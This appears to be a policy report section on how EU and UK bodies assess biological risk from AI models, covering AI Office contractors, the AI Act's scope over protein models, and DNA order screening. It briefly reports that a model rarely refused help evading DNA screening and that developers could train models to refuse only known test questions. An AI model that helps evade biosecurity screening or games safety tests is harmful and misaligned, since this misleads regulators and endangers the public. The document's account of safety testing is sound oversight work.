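The main argument for flexibility is that evidence about biological risk changes too quickly for a fixed legal threshold. A law drafted in 2023 might have relied on question sets that models soon mastered. The results of the Active Site trial suggest that such a law could have restricted models that added little danger while missing a model unusually good at coaching novices.

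Companies choose their own risk tiers but must justify them to the AI Office, review their frameworks at least once a year after release and record every change. If the office considers a tier too lenient, it can ask for the evidence behind it, test the model and require stronger safeguards. Signatories must also interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which should make it harder to defend a tier that follows the wording but ignores an obvious danger.

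This is a good reason not to write a number into the Act, but a weaker reason to let each company choose its own. The AI Office could publish a minimum biological tier, with a recommended test method, and revise it every year. Companies could set stricter limits or propose a better test, but would have to explain any departure from the minimum. The taskforce of signatories could comment on drafts but should not have the final say, because its members would then be setting the standard for their own products.

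## Where the EU AI Office gets its biological expertise

Setting a minimum biological tier, or checking one a company has chosen, requires people who understand both pathogens and AI. The AI Office has no pathogen laboratory, so it pays outside specialists to develop its biological tests. It can also consult a panel of independent experts and the Commission's own research service. HERA and ECDC have no published role in these arrangements.

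### The office's own staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen gave these figures when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She said most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She may have stressed cybersecurity because the question followed revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Pisonero Hernández does not report any mention of biologists.

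The AI Office has a unit for AI in Health and Life Science, but its job is to promote medical AI. Its mission is to support European competitiveness and leadership in AI for health, according to Luxinnovation's profile of the unit's head, *Saila Rinne*. Her team works on genomic and medical imaging data, diagnostic tools and "virtual human twins" (computer models of a patient's body). In January 2026 the unit and the Commission's health department briefed national officials on computing capacity, health data and the rules for medical AI, using slides from the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026).

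The Commission does not appear to have given this unit any part in assessing biological risk. The unit's staff may informally advise their colleagues in AI Safety, and their knowledge of genomic data could be useful. But a specialist in medical scans may not be able to judge a plan for recovering a virus.

The AI Office has more help with cyberattacks than with biological risk. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department to which the office belongs. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ECDC is the nearest equivalent to ENISA for infectious disease, but neither ECDC nor HERA appears to have announced similar access.

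### The contract for CBRN risk

In spring 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help with AI safety (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, May 2025). The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, and bidders had until 25 August (Werner, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). The first of the six lots covers CBRN risk, and the others cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing AI agents.

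The CBRN lot was worth €1.8 million over three years, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post by a procurement adviser. That averages €600,000 a year for four hazards that each need different specialists. AISI paid £210,281 for one randomised trial in biology, so a similar study would take more than a third of the average annual budget.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists the other participants.

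| Organisation | Position | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research and attempts to break safeguards |
| SecureBio | Member | Assessment of biological threats |
| SaferAI | Member | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | Knowledge of CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Technical work on evaluations |

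The consortium and the AI Office begin with workshops on how someone might use a model to cause harm. These should produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, which could form the basis for a minimum biological tier. The contractors then fit existing public tests into this framework. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they must also develop new tests that are private to the Commission. The notice also lists a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, regular briefings on new models and incidents, and complex work on request, such as uplift studies.

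The private tests are especially important for a regulator because a company that knew the questions could train its model to refuse those and little else, which would make the model look safer than it was.

SecureBio is responsible for much of the EU AI Office's biological work (SecureBio, 2026). It will adapt its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which even expert virologists found difficult. It will also write new tests for threats that these miss, measure how well human experts do on the new tests, and build the systems the office needs to test each new model in the same way.

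The consortium does not appear to have published any of this work in the ten months since FAR.AI announced the award. The Commission wanted some of the tests kept private, so the lack of publications is not strong evidence of slow progress. But outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office had usable biological tests when it gained its enforcement powers in August.

GovAI, one of the subcontractors, has published recommendations on the same subject, though it does not present them as work under the contract. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, argues that companies' biological results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Companies have also concentrated on testing the standard public version of a model and have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes for vetted users.

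GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting uplift and a specific response to each capability threshold. Some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code of Practice. The consortium already has to write a reporting template, so it could test the standard format there without waiting for either.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel can advise the AI Office on how to test and classify models, and its members may carry out evaluations for the office.

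The scientific panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority, which would be 31 votes if every member took part. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

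An alert from the panel can lead the AI Office to demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as one with systemic risk. This could be useful for a model that could provide a great deal of information about viruses but fell below the Act's threshold for computing power. However, the panel might struggle to prove its case because it cannot itself demand documents from the developer. It can ask the AI Office to request information, but at least a third of its members must support the request, and the office can refuse it.

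The European Commission says the members' expertise includes model evaluation, misuse, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. It does not list biology separately, but at least two members are biosecurity specialists. Cassidy Nelson, a medical doctor, has led biosecurity work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Jassi Pannu, also a doctor, has worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States. For a full panel to issue an alert about a biological risk, they would have to persuade at least 29 colleagues, most of whom specialise in something else.

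In October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI. It does not appear to have issued an alert about biology.

### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has its own laboratories. So far it has mainly helped the AI Office with methods. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it coordinated a group of experts working on how to decide which models are general-purpose and when they carry systemic risk (Joint Research Centre, 2025). Staff from the centre and the AI Office also wrote a paper in *Science* on how to learn about a model's risks without overburdening companies, which Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises.

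The centre also published *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), which recommends reserving the most rigorous and costly tests for models that reach a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk fields. This would suit the AI Office's small biology budget, but a badly chosen threshold could exempt a model from the test that would have revealed its risks.

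The Joint Research Centre has some knowledge of AI in biology. Its *Biological AI models* (2026) describes research on 480 such models, including their capabilities and readiness for real use. The people who did that work could help the AI Office check a company's biological claims. But the centre has not announced that it tests frontier models for biological risk, and it lacks a defence laboratory's long experience with weapons agents.

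### The absence of HERA and ECDC

FAR.AI and SecureBio do not mention HERA or ECDC in their announcements, and neither does the Commission in its tender notice or description of the panel. HERA and ECDC may still be in contact with the AI Office. HERA and the AI Office are both part of the Commission, so they can consult each other without a contract. The Commission can also ask ECDC for a scientific opinion.

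The absence of ECDC and HERA matters most for the risk modelling workshops. SecureBio can judge whether a model's advice would help someone produce a virus. To estimate the harm, participants would also have to consider how soon European laboratories would notice the virus, whether a vaccine exists and who could make more of it. ECDC and HERA probably know more about these questions than anyone in the consortium. Inviting one person from each would cost little, and it would show the health bodies which scenarios worry the AI Office.

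### Contractors compared with a state laboratory

The Commission took a long time to hire contractors, about nine months from the opening of the tender to FAR.AI's announcement. Britain could ask Dstl for help without a tender, although a state laboratory may have to put more urgent defence work first.

Specialists can work quickly once they have a contract and access to a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio gained access on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio found that an early version, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders). OpenAI then provided a version that refused every such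 request.

However, SecureBio did that work with OpenAI, not for the AI Office, which may not receive a company's model report until the day of release. The two roles could also conflict. If OpenAI cited SecureBio's assessment in its report and the AI Office asked its contractors to check the biology, SecureBio could be reviewing its own work. SecureBio also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which decides whether to give it early access to the next model. The AI Office should give such reviews to biologists who have not tested the model for its developer.

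At a workshop in July, the EU AI Office proposed scoring the outside evaluators that companies use on their qualifications and their freedom from the company's financial, managerial and operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It would make sense for the office to apply the same test to its own contractors.

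Members of the scientific panel cannot work for an AI model provider or have a contract with one, and they must publish their interests. They can, however, have links to the AI Office's contractors. Panel member Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and another member, Markus Anderljung, has led policy research at GovAI. The AI Act requires the office to manage conflicts of interest, so it should keep both of them out of any panel review of the consortium's work.

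SecureBio also builds biological evaluations for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which awarded it a contract before the Commission did. The Commission can benefit from work that SecureBio has already done, and if both clients use the same questions, they can compare their results directly. But a mistake in SecureBio's view of the threat could mislead both of them. SecureBio might also learn things from its US work that it could not share with the Commission, and it has a limited number of virologists to handle urgent requests from both clients. Britain draws on some of the same people, since SaferAI won a British government contract worth about £64,000 in October 2025, according to DSIT.

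A state laboratory has a clearer advantage with classified knowledge. Dstl's scientists can compare a model's answer with secret information about weapons programmes, if they have the right clearance. A contractor's staff can get clearance too, but the tender notice does not mention classified material. EU countries keep control of their own national security secrets and own Europe's defence laboratories, such as the Swedish Defence Research Agency's site in Umeå and the German armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich.

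The AI Office could ask these governments to lend it experts. Some governments would be reluctant to share weapons knowledge with an office that serves 27 countries. A laboratory could reduce the risk of spreading that knowledge by telling the office only whether a model's answer was correct and whether it removed a serious obstacle to making a weapon, without explaining why.

Secrecy also makes it harder to choose good evaluators, because a biologist's most relevant work may be confidential. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop asks experts how the office should take such work into account. The workshop will discuss evaluators who work inside an AI company for long periods, with much the same access as its employees. This arrangement would suit slow laboratory studies, but the evaluators would need to stay independent of people they saw every day.

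The consortium's three-year contract should end in early 2029, and the Commission does not appear to have said what will happen then. The Commission should still have its private tests, but models will probably have mastered some of them, so it will need specialists to write new ones. If a different group won the next contract, its biologists would have to work out why their predecessors had chosen each question and where they had set the pass mark. In Britain, Dstl's permanent staff can pass that knowledge on to their successors, but Dstl would be much harder to replace than a contractor if its advice were poor.

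The AI Office could limit the loss by employing a few biologists of its own in the AI Safety unit. Even without a laboratory, they could commission tests, question a contractor's results and explain old decisions to a new contractor. They could also ask HERA and ECDC for advice, and would know enough biology to use it.

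## Specialised biological models and DNA synthesis orders

Regulators in Brussels and testers in London have so far concentrated on general-purpose models, which people use by writing to them in ordinary language. It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models trained on protein or genome sequences. Anyone who gets a harmful design from either kind of model still has to make it. Researchers usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, so those companies may be able to stop a project that a model's safeguards failed to prevent. Britain asks them to check orders voluntarily, and the EU is considering a law that would make the checks compulsory.

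### What biological models do

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user enters part of a protein's sequence, shape or function and the model predicts the rest. A scientist can try thousands of variants this way much faster than with laboratory tests. ESM3's developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein, the kind biologists use to make parts of a cell glow.

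Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the same abilities could help someone design a vaccine or make a pathogen that evades one. But many biological tools carry much less risk. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, concentrates on tools that help people design or improve biological material. It largely sets aside tools that classify data or check its quality. A rule for all biological AI would therefore cover a lot of low-risk software.

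Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could carry out an attack, but biological models could also make the worst attacks worse. Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps multiply. If an attacker had a 50% chance of succeeding at each step and one failure ended the attempt, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Raising the chance at four of the steps to 60% would roughly double the total, to 0.6⁴ × 0.5³, or about 1.6%.

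These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that success at one step does not affect the next. Qureshi and colleagues based their judgements on ESM3's documentation and ran no experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. A better design is of little use to someone who cannot grow a virus, so the analysis is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating the danger.

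General-purpose models could help more people use specialised biological models, since AI agents can plan a task and run other software, as the Frontier Model Forum explains. The AI Act covers the general-purpose model in this combination but may place no duties on the biological model's developer.

### Whether the AI Act covers them

The Commission can treat a model as carrying systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. Under the EU AI Act, that means it has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The Act does not specify whether performing many tasks within one science is enough to qualify.

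The Commission's guidelines add a more practical test, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these abilities because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It lists chess and weather-prediction models as examples that do not qualify. On the ordinary reading, a model that produces only protein sequences does not qualify either, however capable it is.

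Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposes two ways to include the largest biological models under the Commission's guidelines. The first is to treat protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines do not specify human language. This seems strained, because the Commission chose language for reasons that depend on what people can do with words. Her second argument is stronger and relies on the guidelines' exception for a model that fails the usual test but still shows significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks. ESM3 can predict a protein's shape, suggest its function and design new proteins, so the Commission could reasonably decide that it qualifies.

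The Act itself gives some support for this. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. One of its annexes lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider in deciding whether a model carries systemic risk. That list shows that legislators had biology in mind, but it does not settle the question, because the annex applies to models that are already general-purpose, and some of those can also read sequences.

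Even the wider reading would probably miss the version of ESM3 that is easiest to misuse. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. People can use the larger two, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, only through the company's own service, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues state that training the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the guidelines' threshold. Hopkins gives about the same figure for the largest version, which is much more plausible. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report would take

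6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations.

That is about one-fifteenth of the threshold. The same calculation for the largest version gives 4.5 × 10²³, which is over the threshold and within a factor of three of the published figure. The small model could still qualify under the exception for unusually general models, but its computing power would not help it qualify.

Classifying a biological model as general-purpose would give its developer only basic duties, such as keeping technical documents. The largest ESM3 model took about a tenth of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer would have to assess and reduce biological risks only if the Commission designated the model individually. Hopkins warns that such case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and leave some models out. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research,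 though a university's model could be as capable as a company's.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- designating ESM3 under a broad reading of the current law
- revising the guidelines
- amending the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose
- using other laws, such as export controls

They prefer to combine the first two. The Commission could revise the guidelines without new legislation, but the guidelines are not binding, and a developer could ask the EU's Court of Justice to reject the Commission's interpretation. An amendment would be more secure but take longer. In either case, the test should be based on what a model can do with dangerous biology, not how much computing power went into it.

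For now, the AI Office has the legal power, if the Act applies at all, but most of the expertise belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Office's contractors and a few members of the scientific panel, such as Cassidy Nelson. The uncertainty over the definition could also limit the panel's power to issue a formal alert about a biological model.

### British assessment of biological models

Nelson also helped propose a role for AISI in 2024, while at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, Smith, Rose and colleagues recommended that AISI regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts on the risks. They also wanted AISI and the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, to support work on safeguards, and DSIT to write guidelines for developers. They thought the risks were not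 yet well enough understood for regulation.

The proposal relied on reviews because its authors thought direct tests of biological models were impractical at the time. An expert can often judge a chatbot's written advice by reading it, but may need a laboratory to find out whether a new protein works as predicted. If the predicted function is dangerous, the test itself could be dangerous.

AISI has since taken up part of the proposal. Its October 2026 work on filtering training data is research into safeguards, and it has advertised for a specialist in biological models. It does not appear to have published the regular risk review, and neither DSIT nor its successors appear to have published guidelines for developers of these models. DSIT did issue guidance for organisations that hold genomic data, which developers could use to train such models. The UK government planned to review that guidance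 and decide whether to make it law.

In 2025, two organisations outside government, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the research institute RAND Europe, published something close to the review, a Global Risk Index of biological tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, explains that the index rates tools on how useful their capabilities would be for misuse, how mature they are, and how easily people can get them. A powerful prototype that works only for its inventors may therefore be less urgent than a slightly weaker tool that anyone can download and run.

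The index does not name the tools that reached its final assessment. This avoids giving attackers a list of the most useful ones, but it also prevents hospitals and universities from checking whether their own software is among them. A government could ask for the names in confidence. RAND has since begun a successor, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Regular updates would be useful even without a sudden breakthrough. The NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found "steady, incremental progress" in these tools in spring 2026.

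When the UK government promised in July 2026 to examine options for legislation, it referred to "AI-enabled biological capabilities". That wording could cover both chatbots and protein models, which would avoid the EU's dispute over what counts as general-purpose. But legislators would still have to distinguish dangerous tools from the many that scientists, including those at UKHSA, use every day.

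Nobody in Britain has a specific legal power over developers of biological models. AISI, UKHSA and the researchers behind the index each have some of the expertise. In 2024 AISI belonged to DSIT, so one department could have assessed the risks and written the guidelines. AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, so ministers need to decide whether that department or another will lead.

Managed access is an option short of a ban, in which a developer gives its most capable tools only to people it has checked. The NTI has published a framework covering risk levels, levels of access and ways to confirm that a user is legitimate. Developers cannot control access to a model that people have already downloaded, but someone who uses such a model to design a pathogen may still have to buy DNA from a company that checks its customers.

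### Screening DNA orders in Britain

DNA synthesis means building DNA from chemicals to match a sequence written on a computer. Laboratories use it every day to make vaccines, diagnostic tests and research materials. Companies that screen orders usually check whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A university laboratory that studies a virus may have such a reason, while an unknown buyer with a private address probably does not.

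RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls DNA synthesis a critical point of control because it turns a digital design into physical material. The study also explains why voluntary screening can fail. The supplier pays for screening that benefits everyone, and a company that employs biologists to review suspicious orders may lose business to a cheaper, faster rival that does not.

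British screening guidance is voluntary and addresses both suppliers and customers. DSIT published it on the recommendation of the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, a group of experts from industry, universities and think tanks, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). Officials have since surveyed how widely people follow the guidance, and plan to decide by July 2027 whether to make screening a legal requirement. The progress report that set out this plan did not include the survey's results.

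No authority can currently punish a British supplier simply for ignoring the guidance. If ministers make the guidance law, they will need to choose an enforcer. The business department would be a natural choice if it has inherited the policy from DSIT, but the Home Office already works on the security of pathogens and toxins and has closer ties to the police. Neither has the practical knowledge of pathogens that Dstl and UKHSA have, so the enforcer would need their help to decide which sequences to restrict.

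### The proposed EU Biotech Act

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a much larger law to support the biotechnology industry. Its *European Biotech Act* (2025) argues that national screening rules differ or do not exist, which raises companies' costs, puts some at a disadvantage and weakens prevention. The law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains the proposed rules in more detail.

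| | British guidance | Proposed EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory if adopted |
| Who must act | Nobody, though it advises suppliers and customers | Suppliers, online marketplaces, and laboratories and universities that pass on listed products |
| Suspicious orders | No legal duty under the guidance | Refuse them and report them within 24 hours |
| Penalties | None | Set by each EU country, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover possible |
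| Enforcer | None | National authorities |
| Next step | Decision on a legal requirement by July 2027 | Agreement between the European Parliament and EU governments |

The EU rules would apply to a list of "biotechnology products of concern", which the Commission could update without a new law. They would also cover benchtop synthesis machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. Suppliers would have to confirm who each customer was and where they worked, judge whether the customer had a "legitimate need", and keep records for three years.

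Suppose a supplier with an annual turnover of €40 million receives an order for a listed sequence from a customer who lies about where they work. The supplier would have to refuse the order and report it to a national contact point with links to the police and inspectors. If it deliberately or carelessly sent the DNA anyway, it could face a fine of up to €2 million. The report would be most useful if the contact point could quickly warn other suppliers, since the customer might place the same order elsewhere.

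National authorities, not the AI Office, would therefore enforce the screening rules. This makes sense for checks on customers, since the police in each country can investigate a false name or address. But it could produce 27 standards of enforcement, especially as each country would set its own penalties. A small country may have few inspectors who can tell a dangerous sequence from a harmless related one.

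The proposal would also create an independent Advisory Group on Biosecurity to monitor AI models used in biology. The Commission would have to watch for "biological systemic risk" from these models and propose ways to reduce it, and formal alerts would lead to action by the Commission and national governments. This monitoring could fill part of the gap in the AI Act, because it would not depend on a model being general-purpose. However, White & Case describes no new duty for developers to test their models. The Commission should decide early how the group will work with the AI Office's scientific panel, because otherwise each may leave the same model to the other.

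The European Commission divided the Biotech Act into a proposed regulation, which contains the biosecurity rules, and a proposed directive on genetically modified microbes and other products. EU governments agreed their position on the directive in June 2026, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία*. Parliament adopted its position in November, and talks on the final text are due to begin on 7 December, according to *GM microbes* (2026) by Save Our Seeds, a group that campaigns against looser rules. The regulation does not appear to have reached this stage, so its screening rules could still change.

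The Commission wanted the directive to exempt some modified microbes from requirements for detection methods and monitoring after release, but Parliament voted to keep both requirements for every microbe the EU authorises. Keeping them could also help biosecurity, because a laboratory that found an engineered microbe could more easily check whether it was a legal product.

### Keeping the checks up to date

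Screening DNA orders becomes harder as biological models improve. Most screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but a model might design a protein that has the same function as a dangerous one and a rather different sequence. Suppliers can respond with software that predicts what a sequence would do, and that software also depends on biological models. This is one reason to restrict the riskiest tools while keeping them available to the people who build defences.

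General-purpose models could also help customers avoid the checks. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra raised this concern before the model's release. The people who write screening standards need to know which of a model's suggestions would work, even if they never see the original answers.

In Britain, AISI could find such a weakness, Dstl could confirm it, and the department in charge of the guidance could tell suppliers what to change. In the EU, the AI Office's contractors might find the weakness, the Commission could update the list of restricted products, and national authorities would check that suppliers had responded. The UK and EU have already held a technical exchange that included DNA screening. They could compare weaknesses as well as rules at further meetings, since a customer refused by a British company may order from a European one.

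## How a warning about a model would travel between institutions

A warning about a dangerous AI model could reach health agencies in Britain or the EU, but no published rule guarantees that it would. An invented case helps show where it might stop. Ostrel, the imaginary company from the earlier example, is now American and has signed the Code of Practice. It plans to release a new model, Ostrel 3, in three weeks. AISI tests the model and finds that it gives novices substantial help with dangerous biology.

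### The warning in Britain

AISI can make this discovery only if it receives the model in time, which depends on the US government as well as the developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched three models on 22 September. US officials wanted to ensure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request covered whole models, so it would have delayed AISI's biological tests even though the concern seems to have been about cyberattacks. By mid-October the US administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

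If AISI does get Ostrel 3 in time, Ostrel will probably be among the first to hear the result. AISI says its chemical and biological team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Telling the developer can get weaknesses fixed. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, reports that AISI found more than a dozen in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent during biosecurity tests, and that OpenAI made fixes in response. OpenAI had given AISI versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this work as voluntary.

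AISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Their terms are mostly private. One exception is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), under which Google DeepMind gives AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchanges information on emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts three years and is not legally binding. It has no clause on whom AISI may tell about a dangerous result, though a separate binding agreement could cover that.

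If Ostrel's agreement required its consent before AISI shared confidential details, UKHSA might have to wait while lawyers argued. AISI should get each developer to agree in advance that serious biological findings can go straight to a few named officials at Dstl, UKHSA and the Cabinet Office. Ostrel would reasonably worry about its trade secrets, but UKHSA does not need to know how the model works.

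AISI could ask Dstl to check the biology under their partnership, and the Cabinet Office could brief ministers. UKHSA may be among the "UK officials" who receive AISI's findings, but no public document requires anyone to tell it. In the meantime, only Ostrel can postpone the release.

Officials have a much clearer route to data on diseases. The UK government has built a searchable catalogue of 49 important pathogen datasets and plans to add more than 70. It has also built a single service for departments to request them. Its policy for biosurveillance is to "share data by default" unless there is a good reason not to, such as data protection law. A UKHSA analyst can therefore find out what data exist on a disease in cattle and ask for them. The catalogue is not meant for tests of AI models, but the government could add an entry that gives a contact at AISI without listing any results.

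### The same warning in Brussels

AISI and the AI Office do not appear to have published an agreement to exchange findings. The EU or some of its members may be among the allied governments that AISI informs, but if not, the AI Office will probably depend on Ostrel for the warning. Because nobody has been harmed, none of the fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents applies, and Ostrel's full report on the model is not due until the model is released.

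SecureBio could learn of the problem sooner. It worked with AISI on the test of whether AI agents can recreate biological tools, and it does much of the AI Office's biological work. But SecureBio presumably cannot use one client's confidential results to warn another, so the two institutions cannot rely on their shared contractor to pass on a warning.

Once the warning reaches the AI Office, the office could investigate Ostrel 3 and, if necessary, restrict it, but by then people might already be using the model. Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. National regulators of AI products can ask the Commission to use its powers, but they cannot enforce these rules themselves.

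The AI Act does not appear to require the AI Office to tell HERA or ECDC. However, under the European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in 2026, providers of certain high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must "promptly transmit" the relevant information to a national market surveillance authority, a type of product regulator. That duty would not cover a worrying test result for Ostrel 3, and the recipient is not a health agency, but lawmakers could use it as a model for a duty to inform HERA and ECDC of serious biological findings.

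The AI Office would also need a suitable channel for the warning. The EU's Early Warning and Response System, which health authorities use to alert one another to cross-border threats, is probably the wrong one, because no one is ill and the only evidence of danger so far is a test result.

### What officials may share

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, classified material and anything that affects national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. But these duties do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, so Article 78 would be a weak reason for the AI Office to tell the health bodies nothing.

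HERA is part of the Commission, so it already has the same duty of confidentiality. ECDC is legally separate, and the AI Office might want a written understanding with it before sending Ostrel's test data. A short warning would not need to contain trade secrets. The duty to delete data could also cause a problem if an outbreak began a year after the AI Office closed its case, so the office should at least keep its conclusions and the name of someone who can explain them.

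Article 78 is less helpful for exchanges with Britain. It lets the Commission give confidential information to "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify even if Britain and the EU made such an arrangement.

Classification could also delay the warning. AISI might classify its result because the test drew on intelligence, or because the full explanation would help an attacker. A scientist at UKHSA would then need the right clearance and a reason to see it. Britain and the EU have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2021, which allows them to exchange it but does not oblige either side to share anything.

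AISI could avoid much of this by writing two versions. Cleared specialists would receive the full result, while a wider group of health officials would receive a notice giving the model's name and release date, the kind of user it helped and how confident AISI was. The notice would name no pathogen or method, so a laboratory could not use it to check its tests for the pathogen concerned. A few people at UKHSA and ECDC would therefore need access to the full version, and the authority to ask colleagues for specific checks without explaining why.

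Data protection law should not delay this warning, because the finding is about a model and AISI can leave out the volunteers' names. The law matters much more when investigators want to know what a particular person asked a chatbot.

### When the outbreak comes first

Suppose instead that nobody found the problem before the model's release. Six months later, doctors in an English city report a cluster of unusual infections. UKHSA investigates, and the microbial forensics consortium led by Dstl finds signs that someone may have altered the microbe. No laboratory test can show whether that person used an AI model.

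UKHSA could ask AISI whether any current model could help with such work, if someone at UKHSA thought to ask and knew whom to call. AISI might be able to answer from its existing results. It would be much less likely to know whether a particular person had used Ostrel 3, because it tests models and does not normally need their users' conversations. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind, for instance, bars the two sides from processing personal data between them without a separate data sharing agreement.

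The conversations would be on Ostrel's servers or the suspect's devices. UKHSA has no published route to either, so it would probably depend on the police, who can seek records and search devices in a criminal investigation. Since Ostrel is American, the police would also need a way to get data from abroad. In 2019 Britain and the United States signed an agreement to let investigators in each country obtain data directly from the other's service providers in serious cases. Chatbots were not yet in wide use, so it may be less clear how the agreement applies to them. Britain and the EU also agreed, in the text of their 2025 summit (UK government, *UK-EU Summit*, 2025), to examine why investigators struggle to get data from service providers across the border.

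Data protection law in Britain and the EU allows the use of health data to protect the public from serious threats, subject to safeguards. UKHSA would still need good grounds to give a patient's name to an AI company, and Ostrel would need good grounds to hand over a user's conversations. Ostrel could search its records for a topic instead of a name, but then UKHSA would have to tell the company what it suspected. The search would probably also turn up many students and researchers who had done nothing wrong.

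Even a thorough search might find nothing, because the person may have given a false name or Ostrel may have deleted the conversations. If the person had run a model on their own computer, its developer would probably have no record.

The records could still show what the person had tried to make, how much of it existed and whether anyone else had received the same help. But doctors should not wait for them, since a sequence from a patient's sample is likely to arrive sooner and be more useful for deciding treatment.

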